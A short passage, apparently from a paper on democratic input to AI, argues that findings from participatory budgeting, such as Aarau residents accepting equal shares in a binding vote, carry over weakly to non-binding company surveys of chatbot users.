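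Findings that depend on local institutions carry over least. District budgets make sense because people use the parks near their homes, but chatbot users have no equivalent of districts unless a developer creates one. Residents of Aarau accepted equal shares in a vote that the town had promised to follow, and they could later visit the winning projects. Their approval is weak evidence of how people would react to the same rule in a survey that a company is free to ignore.
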